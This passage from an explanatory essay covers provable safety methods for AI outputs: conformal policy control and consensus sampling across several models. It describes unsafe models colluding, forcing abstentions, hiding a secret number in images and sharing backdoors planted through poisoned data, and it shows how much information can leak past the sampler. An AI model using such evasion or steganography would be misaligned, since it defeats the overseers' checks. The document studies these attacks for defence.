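In one experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in datasets on a robot arm, aerofoil noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues labelled some records infeasible, mostly those that were unusual for their dataset, and set a tolerance of 20 per cent. Each run began with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration. With ten loss-free calibration records, the rule allows a ratio cap of at most 2.5, so the program at first had to stay close to its starting distribution. Over ten steps, the method kept infeasible choices to the target rate while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of a program with no cap.

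The biomolecular test used an artificial scoring function that imitates problems such as improving an antibody. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Some were infeasible, like a protein that a cell cannot produce. Without a cap, the infeasible share rose above 80 per cent during 20 rounds of training. The method controlled this share, and with tolerances above 60 per cent it found slightly better sequences than the uncapped model, probably because it wasted fewer trials. In another test, on a two-dimensional problem with a tolerance of 40 per cent, a standard optimizer exceeded the tolerance at all three settings, while the capped version stayed below it and scored about as well or better.

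The medical question-answering experiment tested the companion method, which adjusts a filter rather than the policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and the filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept this share at or below each of 20 targets between 0.5 and 10 per cent. It retained at least as many true claims as two rival methods, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled which claims were false, by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee covers only the errors it could detect.

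A tolerance of 60 per cent was reasonable in the biomolecular test because an infeasible sequence only wastes a trial. None of the experiments involved a loss nearly as rare or severe as a market crash.

### What changes when designers test the base

The safe policy can itself be a trained model. The firm has tested its cautious model's own orders and can compute their exact probabilities, so it doesn't need to know how closely the model resembles human traders. The bound does not include the distance between the learned base and the demonstrator, an error that a quantilizer would multiply by 1/q.

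But designers have to recognize and measure the harm. For any other harm, they have only the final policy's ratio cap relative to the cautious model, which is 8.4 in the example. They have no test of how much of that harm the cautious model does.

Some harms cannot be observed even in principle. For example, nobody can see whether a treatment left a patient worse off than no treatment would have, because only one of the two outcomes occurs. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) handles the case where each outcome is either good or bad. A harmed patient would do badly with treatment and well without it, so each observed outcome gives partial evidence of harm. With data from a randomized experiment, the method limits the probability of treating a patient whom the treatment would harm, for any sample size and without a model of the outcomes.

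Extending this to many steps requires stronger assumptions. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) give an example with four patients and two decisions, where always choosing surgery gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms patients half the time. Using surgery only at the first step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. To estimate such rates from real data, they assume a value for the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without surgery. This correlation cannot be estimated from any data, so they recommend trying a range of values.

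### Accepting only what several models would produce

Test results can't help with harms that no test can detect. Kalai and colleagues are concerned with models that hide secret messages in ordinary-looking images or plant security flaws in long programs. They cite proofs that inspecting the output alone can't always reveal these harms. Their sampler therefore uses the probabilities that different models assign to the same output.

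Suppose designers have k models and believe that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the sampler picks a model at random, draws an output y from it, and looks up the probability that every model gives to y. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities of y)/(average of all k probabilities of y)

If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains.

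The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of accepting it leaves the average of the s lowest, g(y). Over R rounds, the sampler therefore returns y with probability at most R × g(y). But g(y) can't exceed the average probability of y under any s of the models, including the s safest. Adding up over all harmful outputs gives

P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average probability of harm under the s safest models)

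This is a ratio cap of R, with the average of the s safest models as the base. Designers don't have to know which models make up that base or which outputs are harmful.

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the chance that a single round succeeds. The sampler abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. When it answers, it returns y with probability g(y)/Z, whichever round it stops in, so the cap never exceeds 1/Z, however large R is. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other rule that abstains equally often has a lower worst-case ratio.

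Take three models, with s = 2. Models A and B are safe, and model C is trying to crash the market.

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hold | 0.49999 | 0.69999 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Crash the market | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.00001 |

Each round succeeds with probability 0.45. With R = 5, the sampler abstains 5 per cent of the time and crashes the market about 2 times in 100,000, within the theorem's limit of 5 in 100,000. Picking a model at random and using its output would crash the market 30 per cent of the time.

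Model C could cause more abstentions by giving no probability to buying or holding. Z would then fall to 0.4, the lowest value C can force, which is half the overlap between A and B (one minus their total variation distance). With s = 1, one safe model would be enough for the risk bound, but C could block every answer. The imitator that asks for help applies this stricter rule to the models in its top set, giving each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

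The sampler also limits how much a model can communicate secretly. It behaves exactly as if it drew R outputs from the safe models and let the unsafe ones choose one to return or abstain. That choice has R + 1 possible results, so one answer reveals at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3, an unsafe model needs at least 34 answers to pass on a 67-bit secret.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number (67 bits) in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images. Over 30 prompts, the sampler never returned an altered image. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with R = 1, 23 per cent with R = 2, 10 per cent with R = 3 and none with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of altered images could still be as high as 12 per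 cent. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely (Z = 0.5), which is the easiest possible case.

Separately trained models may overlap very little. Suppose a text has 100 places where either of two wordings would do. At each place, one model uses the first wording 60 per cent of the time, and another uses the second 60 per cent of the time. Over whole texts, their overlap is about 4 per cent. An adversarial third model can reduce Z to 2 per cent, and the sampler then needs about 230 rounds to keep abstentions to 1 per cent. With 1,000 such places, the overlap is less than one in 700 million. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

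One suggestion is to use the method for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers. Another is to have large models pass brief hints to a small trusted model that writes the final text. Real language models may also overlap more than this example implies, because they tend to continue a text in its existing style.

### When models share a flaw

If three models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least two are unsafe is 2.8 per cent. That chance can be as high as 10 per cent if the danger comes from something they all share, such as the same training data.

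Agreement between B and C then makes a crash more likely. Suppose both models crash the market with probability 0.9 and buy or hold with probability 0.05 each, while A is unchanged. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.45 for a crash and 0.05 for each of the others. With R = 5, the sampler crashes the market 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a model picked at random. The theorem still holds, but its limit of 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 is vacuous because it exceeds 1.

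For this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. To get a backdoor past the sampler, an attacker must plant the same one in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers. However, a backdoor can spread without a separate attack on each developer. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant one, and every model trained on the same web pages might learn from them.

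### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces reliable consensus sampling, which always gives an answer. If the sampler rejects R outputs in a row, and R is at least s, it keeps the s outputs that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest total. This is meant to stop unsafe models from blocking good answers by giving them very low probabilities.

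This final step adds a term to the risk bound, equal to (1 − Z)^R times the probability that the step returns something harmful. The paper treats the term as negligible, which is reasonable only if Z is not tiny. For long texts with little overlap, (1 − Z)^R is close to 1, so the bound is weakest where the original sampler would have abstained.

The extra risk is large even in the three-model example, where Z is 0.45. With R = 5, the sampler reaches the final step 5 per cent of the time. In about a quarter of those cases, at least four of the five rejected outputs are crashes, so the two it keeps include a crash. The sampler then outputs the crash, because model C gives it a probability of 0.9. The overall chance of a crash is about 1.3 per cent, roughly 600 times the chance with abstention.

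The experiments simulated unsafe models by distorting the output probabilities of three Qwen language models, and an answer counted as safe if a safe model had produced it. The table's figures for unsafe models are what remains after subtracting safe answers and abstentions.

| Setting | Original: safe model answers | Original: abstains | Original: unsafe model answers | Reliable: safe model answers | Reliable: unsafe model answers |
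|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% | 82.88% | 17.12% |
| Half unsafe | 15.83% | 72.52% | 11.65% | 81.49% | 18.51% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% | 67.90% | 32.10% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a fivefold improvement in the rate of safe answers. The new version is more useful, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it also delivers an unsafe model's answer 1.6 to 2.2 times as often as the original, because it answers in cases where the original would have abstained. If abstaining is harmless and a bad answer could be catastrophic, the original is safer.

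The paper also proposes removing models that later turn out to have supported an unsafe answer. In simulations, this method identified unsafe models with about 90 per cent accuracy. It works only for harms that somebody eventually notices, so it can't find a model that hides messages successfully.

### What each method depends on

| | Conformal policy control | Consensus sampling | Reliable consensus sampling |
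|---|---|---|---|
| What designers must trust | One safe policy, and their measure of loss | At least s of the k models | At least s of the k models, and enough overlap between them |
| What they must observe | Losses from a sample of the safe policy's actions | Every model's probability of each output drawn | Every model's probability of each output drawn |
| What happens if the trusted models are unsafe | Testing may reveal it, if the loss is common enough | The sampler may favour the shared flaw | The sampler may favour the shared flaw |
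| What happens if the models differ too much | The agent stays close to the safe policy | The sampler abstains | The sampler answers without a useful bound |

Conformal policy control is more likely than consensus sampling to give a warning when its main assumption is false. If the safe policy causes more measured losses than designers believed, the adjusted loss will tend to exceed r at every β. The procedure then falls back on the safe policy, which is itself causing the losses, so designers should stop and investigate. They get no warning if the market changes after the test, unless they keep monitoring it. With consensus sampling, a flaw shared by the models makes them agree more often, so designers would see fewer abstentions than usual.

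Both guarantees, like the guardrail's limit, apply to one decision at a time. In the first three-model example, the chance of a crash is about 2 in 100,000 for each answer and about 2 per cent over 1,000 answers. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to agents whose individually harmless actions could add up to a disaster, as with the 17 sales.
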